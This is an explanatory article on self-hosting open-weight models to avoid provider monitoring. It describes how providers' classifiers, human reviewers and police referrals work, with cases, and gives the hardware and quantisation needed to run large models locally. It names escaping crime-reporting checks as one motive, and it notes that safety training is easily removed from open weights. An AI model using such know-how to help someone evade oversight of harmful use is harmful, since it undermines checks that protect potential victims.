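# Self-hosting open-weight language models to avoid provider monitoring: practical and legal limits

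## What running a model without its provider means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people use one through an online service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The company that built the model, known as the provider, runs it on its own computers and sends back the answers. Every request a user types (a prompt) passes through those computers, so the provider can scan, store, review and report it. These practices make up provider monitoring.

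Self-hosting means running a model on hardware that the user owns and controls, with no provider involved. Almost all self-hosters use open-weight models, which developers publish as files anyone can download. Other people go only part of the way by paying a different company to run an open-weight model, renting a machine in a data centre, or sharing one with friends. Motives range from keeping patients' files confidential to escaping checks that would stop or report a crime.

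### The path of a prompt

When someone asks a provider's chatbot about a diagnosis, the question passes through several places where somebody could read it or keep a copy.

1. The user's device. The browser or app holds the text and may save the conversation. Anyone who controls the device can read it there, whether that is a relative who knows the password, an employer who manages the laptop or the author of a piece of malware.
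2. The network. The app encrypts the text before sending it. The internet company and the owner of the wifi can see that the device has connected to the provider, and when, but they cannot read the words.
3. The provider's receiving servers. These decrypt the text and link it to an account, which usually carries an email address and often payment details. From here on the provider has the words in readable form, and automated filters can check them.
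4. The machines that run the model. Specialised chips (GPUs, originally made for computer graphics) work out the answer, and their memory holds the prompt while they do so.
5. Outside tools. If the model searches the web in order to answer, part of the question may go to a search company as a query.
6. Storage. The provider normally saves the conversation in the user's history, and it may keep a separate copy in logs that it uses to detect abuse.

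The answer then travels back by the same route, sometimes through a second set of filters, and the device may save that too.

Network encryption protects a chatbot prompt less than it protects a message in a private messenger. Signal relays messages that only the recipient can decrypt, but the recipient of a chatbot prompt is the provider's own computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can therefore read conversations if they need to, even those they do not use for training, according to *Confer*, a heise online report on a private chatbot created by Signal's founder.

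Cryptographers can compute on data without decrypting it. *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) accepts that these methods give strong privacy, but finds that the extra computation and traffic often make them impractical for large services. It proposes a less demanding method, in which software on the user's device generates decoy prompts that begin in the same way as the real one, adds some random noise, shuffles the batch and sends all of it. The provider answers every prompt without knowing which one is real. The tests used small, old models such as Llama 2 7B, so the method is some way from being an everyday alternative to leaving a provider.

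A company can also promise zero data retention, meaning it will not store prompts and answers after serving the request. The text is still readable at the fourth step, and the promise can have exceptions. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw the promise for particular business customers and models and keep their prompts in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it.

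### What a downloaded model consists of

Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts text well. Nearly all parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and people tend to use the two words interchangeably. After training, the weights are fixed numbers stored in a large file or a few hundred files.

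Inference means running the trained model to produce an answer. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and combines those lists with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to get a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, it keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a working memory called the KV cache. Liu and colleagues explain that this cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. The weights do not change during inference, so a downloaded model does not retain what its user types.

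Quantisation shrinks a model's files by storing each weight with fewer bits. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, a directory entry based on Amazon's own documents, lists three published versions, which take up 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 1.17 terabytes at 8 bits and 626 gigabytes at 4 bits. Even the smallest is far too big for the memory of an ordinary computer. Storing fewer bits can also lower the quality of the answers. Some developers first release a model at 4 bits, so "unquantised" only means that nobody has reduced the precision since the release.

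To run such a model, a person needs the weights, a program to run inference, and hardware with enough memory. Free programs include llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama. Every step described above is arithmetic on files the user already has, and none of it requires the developer's permission or an internet connection. OpenAI, which publishes two open-weight models called gpt-oss, states that it does not receive the data people send to self-hosted copies unless they choose to share it or use one of its managed hosting partners. The download leaves a trace with the website that supplies the files, which for most models is Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI put its flagship model there in November.

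The developer gives up control at the same moment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published by the UK government, describes such releases as irreversible. Hugging Face can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's disks, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. A self-hosted model may still refuse a request, because the effects of the developer's training are in the weights. Meta gave its open-weight model Muse Spark Open extra safety training because a copy on someone else's computer has none of the filters on Meta's own service. According to the same report, users can remove such training much more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one.

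### Who makes these models, and how open they are

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put open and closed models on one scale and counted how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

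So a person who stops using the providers gives up roughly three months of progress on this measure, though the loss depends heavily on the task. In tests that Amazon (2026) ran for Ergo's launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 71.3 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench Science, Kimi scored 35.7 and Claude scored 61.2.

American developers were much further behind until the autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated in October that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Usage leans the same way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, and found that eight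 of the ten most used in August had open weights. Seven of those eight were Chinese. (People who use a provider's own app do not appear in these figures.)

News reports often call all of these models "open source", and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explained that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. Open source software, by contrast, comes with the human-readable code needed to rebuild it and a licence to use and change it for any purpose. Someone with only a model's weights can run and adjust the model, but cannot retrace how the developer made it or check its training data.

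In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large advanced economies, agreed on a non-binding set of labels for the different degrees of openness:

- "Weights Available AI" is free to download with the code needed to run it, but the licence restricts its use.
- "Open Weights AI" offers the same files under a true open source licence.
- "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data. Where law or technical limits make it impossible to share some of the data, a detailed description can take its place.
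- "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no such exception.

In everyday usage, "open-weight" usually covers both of the less open labels. Muse Spark Open belongs under "Weights Available" because its licence, according to Lambert, imposes an acceptable use policy and requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million a month. Very few developers qualify for the most open label. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The exceptions come from publicly minded institutions, such as a Swiss consortium that released its model's weights, code and data together.

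The distinction matters little for keeping prompts private, since the user needs only the weights and the code to run them. It matters more for what the user may lawfully do with the model, and for anyone who wants to know what went into it.

### Five arrangements

The table lists the options by how much the user controls. An open-weight host is a company that runs open-weight models, usually developed by others, for paying users. A rented GPU is a machine in a cloud company's data centre on which the user installs the model. A hardware enclave is a protected area of a processor, meant to hide data even from the machine's operator.

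| Arrangement | Who can technically read the prompt | Whom a court can order to hand it over | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own service | The provider | The provider; the user | The provider |
| An open-weight host | The host and any cloud company it rents from, unless an enclave shuts them out | The host; the user | The host, though others may offer the same model |
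| A rented GPU | The user and the cloud company, unless an enclave shuts the company out | The cloud company, for whatever it holds; the user | The cloud company, though the user can take the weights elsewhere |
| Hardware shared with friends | Whoever administers the machine; if the model runs across several machines, possibly each owner | Any friend who holds a copy; the user | The friend who keeps the hardware |
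| One's own machine | The user and anyone who gains access to the machine | The user, whose machine the police may also seize | Nobody from a distance |

The word "technically" in the second column matters because a cloud company that could inspect a customer's machine may never do so. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a paper on shielding prompts from cloud operators, assumes an operator that runs every job faithfully but also analyses the prompts to learn about its clients. Security researchers call this operator "honest-but-curious". The assumption is common in their field and is not evidence that cloud companies behave this way. Court orders also cannot recover past prompts that nobody kept.

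The last column reflects who holds the weights. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026) stresses that people can use a closed model only on its developer's terms. A user whom the developer bans therefore cannot get that model elsewhere, while a user banned by an open-weight host can often find the same model at another host the same day.

The privacy of each arrangement depends on whom the user wants to keep out. All four alternatives avoid monitoring by the provider, since the developer of an open-weight model normally sees nothing in any of them. But two of the four replace the provider with another company, which may be more or less trustworthy.

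Investigators who want someone's chatbot history can go to the company that stores it, sometimes without the user finding out. If the only copy is on the user's own machine, they have to go to the user or seize the machine. This makes a quiet or routine request much harder, but a search warrant can still cover the prompts.

Self-hosting can make prompts easier for a partner, flatmate, colleague or thief to read. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) recovered the plain text of prompts from a computer's memory after the model had finished answering, and found that some popular programs for running models at home also save prompts unencrypted. On a shared family computer, that may expose more than a chatbot account with a good password would. When friends share hardware, the one who looks after the machine could read the others' prompts. That friend probably has no privacy policy or compliance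 department, and may be the last person a user would want to see a question about a medical diagnosis.

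## How providers monitor users, and why some leave

Providers first check prompts with software. If the software flags a conversation, a person may read it, which can lead to a ban or a call to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for ChatGPT. Anthropic's procedure is harder to reconstruct, though an arrest report from Florida describes a similar one.

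### From the filter to the police

OpenAI's first stage combines several automated tools. Classifiers are programs trained to sort text into categories, for example by estimating how likely a message is to be about planning an attack. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Blocklists catch specific items the company has already banned. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, language models that work through a question before answering it. The tools examine behaviour as well as text. OpenAI has also worked on ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that build up over a long conversation, so a message that would pass on its own can count towards a pattern.

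When the tools flag a conversation or an account, trained reviewers read the exchange and the surrounding conversation, and consider any relevant earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer study. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent or nuance behind it. A thriller writer and a would-be attacker, for example, may ask much the same question. The company says it limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality.

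If the reviewers find a serious breach, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. In October 2026 the company announced a milder, automatic measure. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters report.

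Most cases go no further than the company and the user. In a few, OpenAI investigates further, rates the risk against a set of criteria, and notifies the police if it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. OpenAI may also warn parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its system and reviewers see signs of acute distress, though the parents cannot read the conversation. Since July, it has also told these parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026).

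US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes reports to the police, so the company does not have to judge whether harm is imminent. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The company released another detection tool in November, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

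### How long companies keep chats

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history at once, but the company's copy lasts longer. Under their late-2025 policies, OpenAI and Anthropic generally had up to 30 days to erase it. Chats that users did not delete stayed in their accounts indefinitely. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, though users could choose a shorter or longer period. Even when users turned Gemini's history off, Google kept their chats for up to 72 hours.

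Providers could keep flagged or reviewed chats for longer. Anthropic could keep a conversation for up to two years if its systems had flagged it as breaking its rules, and its classifier scores for up to seven years. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user had deleted the original. OpenAI could keep chats beyond its 30-day limit for security and legal reasons, and set no fixed limit in those cases. Anthropic could also store chats for up to five years if the user let it train on them.

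OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI normally kept prompts sent by a customer's own software for up to 30 days in logs that it used to look for abuse. Customers with an approved zero-retention agreement could avoid those logs, but such an agreement does not stop monitoring. Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers even for customers who had one.

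Companies revise these retention periods, so anyone who depends on one needs to check the current policy. Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on 10 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). A court order can also require a company to keep chats it would otherwise delete.

### Tumbler Ridge and the looser criteria

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to Canadian police cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada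 Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI had loosened its reporting criteria "several months" earlier. It had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and policing, and no longer expected users to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered it today. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria.

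It does disclose a second failure, in OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return. The system missed another ChatGPT account the attacker had used, which the company found only after her name became public and then gave to the police. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, a direct contact for Canadian police and regular checks on the thresholds in the automated filters.

If a provider bans a user it considers dangerous without telling the police, it may lose track of that person unless they return and it notices, and the police never learn of the concern. Looser referral criteria reduce that problem, but they also lead providers to report more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

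### How often providers call the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. It published the figure on 30 October without giving the countries involved, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests, the total for any earlier quarter or the number of conversations that led to the referrals (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the looser criteria have doubled the number of referrals or barely changed it.

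The figure is large compared with the 146 government requests for the content of users' data that OpenAI counted in the first half of 2026. The periods differ, and one request may cover more material than one referral, but a user worried about the police reading a chat has reason to consider referrals as well as warrants.

OpenAI says that its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and it cites two news stories as support. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. (He was therefore arrested in June, before the quarter that the figure covers.)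 His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether a message was a plan, an answer to a question or part of a story.

Anthropic has published no comparable total, but at least three of its reports became public between August and December 2026.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company banned his account and contacted the city's police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man told a local news site that he had been joking. By 4 September, police had not arrested or charged him.

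*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the case of a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. The platform passed her messages to a human review team, which reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary". She is charged with a second-degree felony under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. The messages are therefore the alleged crime itself, as well as evidence of what she might have done. The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

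In the most recent case, a South Korean man in his forties, annoyed by one of Claude's answers on 24 November, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Kim's report for the Korean news site iNews24, *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (2026), says that Anthropic immediately gave his messages and user details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The Korean police used his internet address to identify him. On 2 December, officers went to his flat in Namyangju, near Seoul, with a special operations unit on standby. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes the visit as a raid to check for explosives. The man said he had been angry and was not serious. Police reportedly found no explosives, decided he posed no danger and closed the case on the spot.

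Two of these three users had threatened Anthropic or its staff, so the known cases are a poor guide to how the company treats threats against anyone else. Two of the three said they were joking, but someone who reads only the text has little way of knowing, and a company that waits until it is certain may act too late. A mistaken or excessive report can also do harm, as in the Korean case, where armed police visited a man over something he had typed in anger.

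### Thresholds and mistakes

Constantin reports that Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". As written, this is broader than OpenAI's test, which concerns imminent harm to people. But the policy describes what Anthropic may do, and its reviewers could follow a much stricter rule. Brinsa looked for such a rule and found no published account of who decides, how quickly, at what threshold, or what happens to flagged conversations that nobody reports.

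OpenAI has published its "imminent and credible" standard, but the standard is loose. The company has not defined the warning signs that will make ChatGPT more cautious or end a chat, and Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has given no numbers for ended chats, paused accounts or bans. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, OpenAI has promised to include "relevant data" but has not said which data.

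The most important missing number is the rate of false positives, which are harmless conversations that the system flags as dangerous. Even a very accurate filter produces many of them when real threats are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 10 million conversations contain a real plan for violence, and that a filter catches 95 of these and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so more than nine in ten of the conversations it flags will be harmless.

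Human review is meant to clear flagged but harmless conversations before the user loses an account or hears from the police. But reviewers have to read these conversations to clear them, so the users still lose privacy, and they may never find out that someone read their chats.

### Reasons for leaving

It is hard to say how many people leave because of monitoring. Mozilla's figures for traffic on OpenRouter show heavy use of open-weight models, but not why people choose them. Many of those users may want a lower price, and they still send their prompts to a company.

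In *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Lee (2026) argues for leaving, writing as a security engineer who finds language models extremely useful. Much of the argument is based on distrust of the two companies. Lee thinks that, for now, both probably respect the setting that keeps chats out of training, but doubts that anyone should rely on it in the long term. Lee also has a political objection to giving money to people who, in Lee's view, are gambling with everyone's future to build a superhuman AI.

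The same distrust extends to some developers of open-weight models. Lee praises GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but advises readers not to open an account with Z.ai because the company's coding assistant had been uploading users' source code to a cloud service without their consent. Lee also assumes that Chinese companies will share customers' data with their government. On this view, people can safely use the model without the developer's service, but only because they can download its weights.

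Some professionals have a duty of confidentiality. A journalist who pastes in notes from a secret source, or a lawyer who uploads a client's file, gives a copy to a company that the source or client never chose. In 2024, the American Bar Association advised US lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into AI tools that learn from what users type. A contract with the provider may be enough for many firms, but it helps less if they worry that the provider's own staff might read a flagged passage. Criminal lawyers and crime reporters handle the kind of text that filters are designed to flag.

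People who write intimate or fictional material face a similar problem, though without the professional duty. The Florida woman's remark about her diary suggests that some people write to a chatbot as if nobody else will read it, although her case is unusual and she had not left the provider. OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and says it aims to allow this. A novelist who spends months writing about a murderer's inner life still has to trust the filters and reviewers to identify the work as fiction.

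Other users mainly want fewer refusals. Lee complains that the automated checks on security work are very strict and that "false positives happen all the time". This is one engineer's experience, with no figure for how often it happens. Looking for software flaws to fix resembles looking for flaws to exploit. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give approved security researchers looser limits. Lee sees some merit in restricting powerful models, but objects to two chief executives deciding who qualifies.

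A provider can also make its hosted model refuse more requests overnight, but nobody can do this remotely to a model that a user has downloaded. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's October changes reduce the detail ChatGPT gives about past mass attacks, regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, and even when the facts are available elsewhere online. A historian of terrorism will therefore get less detail from the same subscription.

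Some users fear losing access. A ban can cut a person off from a tool they use for work every day. Even customers in good standing can lose a model, as happened in June 2026 when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two. Nobody can withdraw weights that a user has already downloaded, though the law may still restrict what the user does with them.

Some people leave because they want help with something harmful. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after her first was banned, so a ban does not always end a dangerous person's interest in a chatbot. Because she stayed with ChatGPT, OpenAI still had a chance of noticing her. It loses that chance when someone moves to a self-hosted model, whether to cause harm or, like a journalist, to protect a source. Both departures look the same to the provider, which makes it difficult to count how many users leave for either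 reason.

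## How much memory and speed a full-size model needs

Someone who stops using hosted providers but wants answers of similar quality needs a machine with enough memory to hold one of the largest open-weight models. Two short calculations show whether a given model fits on a machine and how fast it could generate text there.

> memory needed = total parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + overhead
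>
> maximum tokens per second for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A byte is 8 bits, so a 16-bit parameter takes two bytes and a 4-bit parameter takes half a byte. The overhead covers the program itself and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers passed between the model's layers. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from memory each second. It limits speed because the processor has to read the weights again for every token, and with only one user it does the arithmetic faster than it can read them.

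The second formula gives the maximum writing speed, and real machines are slower. Reading a prompt is much faster than writing because the software can process many tokens each time it fetches the weights. The programmer antirez ran a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory. The model read about 150 tokens a second and wrote 10 to 13. Even at that reading speed, a 30,000-token document would take more than three minutes to read before the answer began.

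### Why using fewer weights does not save memory

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts in each layer process every token.

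This cuts the arithmetic to about a twenty-seventh of what it would be if every parameter took part, but the model needs just as much memory. Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, explains that the router can pick any of the experts and that nobody can predict which ones the next token will need. Across K3's 92 expert layers, one token uses 1,472 of about 82,000 experts and the next token uses a different selection, so every expert has to be stored where it can be read quickly.

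A user could leave the experts on a disk and fetch them as needed, but this is extremely slow. A program called WASTE, announced in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, ran K3 this way on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. Even with the experts compressed to 3 bits, it had to fetch about 17 gigabytes of them per token, and it produced roughly one token every three seconds. At that speed a 500-token answer takes about 25 minutes, plus the time K3 takes to write out its reasoning, which it always does before answering.

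### The sums for Kimi K3

At exactly 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes. The released files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed versions of models. (Some people give the size as 1.42 terabytes, because they count in units based on powers of two.)

The files are larger than 1.4 terabytes mainly because Moonshot stored only the routed experts, the ones the router chooses between, at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists the parts that stay at higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, and the two experts that are always active. The dimensions on the same page imply this split:

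| Part of K3 | Parameters | Size in the files | Read for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts, about 4 bits | 2.72 trillion | 1.45 TB | 26 GB |
| Everything else, 16 bits | 55 billion | 0.11 TB | 111 GB |
| Total | 2.78 trillion | 1.56 TB | 137 GB |

A server with fast ordinary memory can read about 576 gigabytes a second, so K3 can generate at most about four tokens a second on it. At that speed, which is a little slower than most people read, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least eight minutes.

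Other estimates are more optimistic. Featherless calculates 52 gigabytes per token and a ceiling of 11 tokens a second, but this treats all 104 billion active parameters as 4-bit numbers. In another discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user planning a home-built server arrived at 25 gigabytes per token by counting only the experts.

One useful idea in that user's plan is to keep the 111 gigabytes outside the routed experts in the much faster memory of a few GPUs, and the experts in ordinary memory. This helps because every token uses the same 111 gigabytes. The server then reads only 26 gigabytes per token from the slower memory, which raises the maximum speed to about 22 tokens a second, not counting the time the GPUs need. The GPUs must have more than 111 gigabytes of memory between them, or the user has to compress those 111 gigabytes too.

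K3's KV cache is small for a model of this size. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind the inference program vLLM, most of the layers keep a fixed-size record of the conversation instead of a growing cache. The other 24 layers store data for every token. Based on SemiAnalysis' figures for the model's dimensions, they need about 28 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, or 29 gigabytes for the longest conversation K3 accepts, about a million tokens. The processor has to read this cache as well as the weights, so a very long conversation would lower the maximum speed from about 4.2 tokens a second to 3.5.

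Running K3 entirely on GPUs takes data-centre equipment. The vLLM team writes that the model "can barely fit" in one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, which suits a company with many customers because one read of the weights from memory can produce the next token in many conversations at once, instead of the single token a lone user would get.

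Speculative decoding recovers part of that loss. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so one pass through the weights can yield several tokens. On sixteen chips, vLLM raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The gain is larger when the text is more predictable, and each check yielded about 4.7 tokens for code and 2.6 for creative writing. A machine that keeps the experts in slow memory would probably gain less, because the predicted tokens use different experts and the processor has to fetch them all.

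### A mid-sized and a small model

Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them per token. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* lists the full-precision files at 610 gigabytes. K2.6 also stores its experts at 4 bits and its other weights at 16 bits, and by the same method, it reads about 34 gigabytes per token.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B represents the small models. It is "dense", meaning that it uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token.

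| Model and precision | Memory for the weights | Read for each token | Ceiling at 576 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,560 GB | 137 GB | 4 tokens a second |
| Kimi K2.6, as released | 610 GB | 34 GB | 17 tokens a second |
| Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits | 54 GB | 54 GB | 11 tokens a second |
| Qwen3.6-27B at about 4 bits | 15 GB | 15 GB | 38 tokens a second |

K2.6 needs about 11 times as much memory as the 16-bit Qwen model, yet it could generate text faster on the same server because it reads fewer bytes per token. But few people own a machine with the 610 gigabytes of memory it needs. The 4-bit Qwen model fits on the largest consumer graphics cards, which have 32 gigabytes, with room left for the KV cache. It would also run on an ordinary desktop without such a card. A user in the WASTE discussion estimated that a desktop can read about 154 gigabytes a second from its main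 memory, which would limit the model to at most ten tokens a second.

### How quantisation works

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. In MXFP4, the 4-bit format used for K3's experts, the software splits the weights into groups of 32 and gives each group a shared multiplier, which is a power of two. It stores each weight as one of the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, or the negative of one of these. Suppose a weight is 0.043 and its group's multiplier is 1/64. Dividing 0.043 by 1/64 gives about 2.75, and the nearest value on the list is 3, so the model uses 3/64, or about 0.047. The multiplier takes 8 bits, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

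Three bits allow only eight values and two bits only four, so rounding is much coarser. Many compressed files therefore mix precisions, using more bits for the parts where errors do the most damage. Unsloth's "2-bit" K3, for example, averages about 2.5 bits per parameter.

Anyone can compress a finished model in this way, which engineers call post-training quantisation. A developer can also prepare a model for the rounding during training, which is called quantisation-aware training. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes this method for another mixture-of-experts model. The training software rounds the experts' weights to 4 bits whenever the model produces text, so the model learns to work with the rounded values. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the rounded values don't show which way to adjust the weight. The software therefore ignores the rounding when it calculates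 the adjustments.

### The dispute over K3's precision

Moonshot used quantisation-aware training for K3, which led to an argument on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. A user who had written a hardware guide said the released weights were ordinary 16-bit numbers. Another user pointed to the model card and noted that the files were smaller than the 5.6 terabytes that 2.8 trillion parameters would fill at 16 bits. The first user agreed, but then claimed that the weights "never existed in FP16", a 16-bit format.

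The file size disproves the first claim, although the attention layers do use 16-bit numbers. The second claim goes further than Moonshot's model card, which says quantisation-aware training was used "from the SFT stage onward". SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is a late stage in which a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text learns from example answers. Moonshot does not give the precision of the earlier training, but it was very probably higher than 4 bits, because training a whole model in MXFP4 is still experimental. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) had to simulate the 4-bit arithmetic because the chips it used could not perform it directly, and reported no gain in speed.

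"Unquantised" K3 therefore means the 1.56-terabyte release with 4-bit experts. Moonshot may have kept more precise weights from training, but it tuned the model to work with the rounded weights, so users are probably not missing a better version. Amazon's most precise release of Ergo uses 16 bits per parameter, so unquantised Ergo takes up more space than unquantised K3, even though it has less than half as many parameters.

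File names and labels can be misleading about a model's size. Unsloth calls its exact copy of K3 "Q8", although the experts in it are still 4-bit, and its "Q4" file is only 50 gigabytes smaller. Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and has the same parameter counts. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report by 问舟 (2026), gives its size as 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Hugging Face labels Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* "8-bit precision", but that doesn't establish how large the weights are, since K3 itself combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. A buyer should check the total size of the files before choosing a machine.

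### What fewer bits cost

For short questions, 4 bits are usually enough. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) compressed models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families to 4 and 3 bits and found that scores on general tests usually changed little. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* page reports a similarly small change for a version of Kimi K2.6 converted from one 4-bit format to another, with the activations also cut to 4 bits. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 89.6% to 89.1%.

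Long reasoning is more fragile, because an early mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. But *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), which tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming, found no meaningful loss with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. It found significant risks at lower precision. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) also found that accuracy largely held up at 8 and 4 bits.

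At 3 bits the losses become noticeable, especially in small models and on hard problems. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 4% of its accuracy on average with one compression method. The 2026 study also found that 3-bit models produced longer reasoning, 32% longer in one test, whereas the 2025 study did not. If the newer result holds, 3 bits may save memory without saving time, because reasoning that is a third longer would cancel the gain from fetching the weights about a third faster than at 4 bits.

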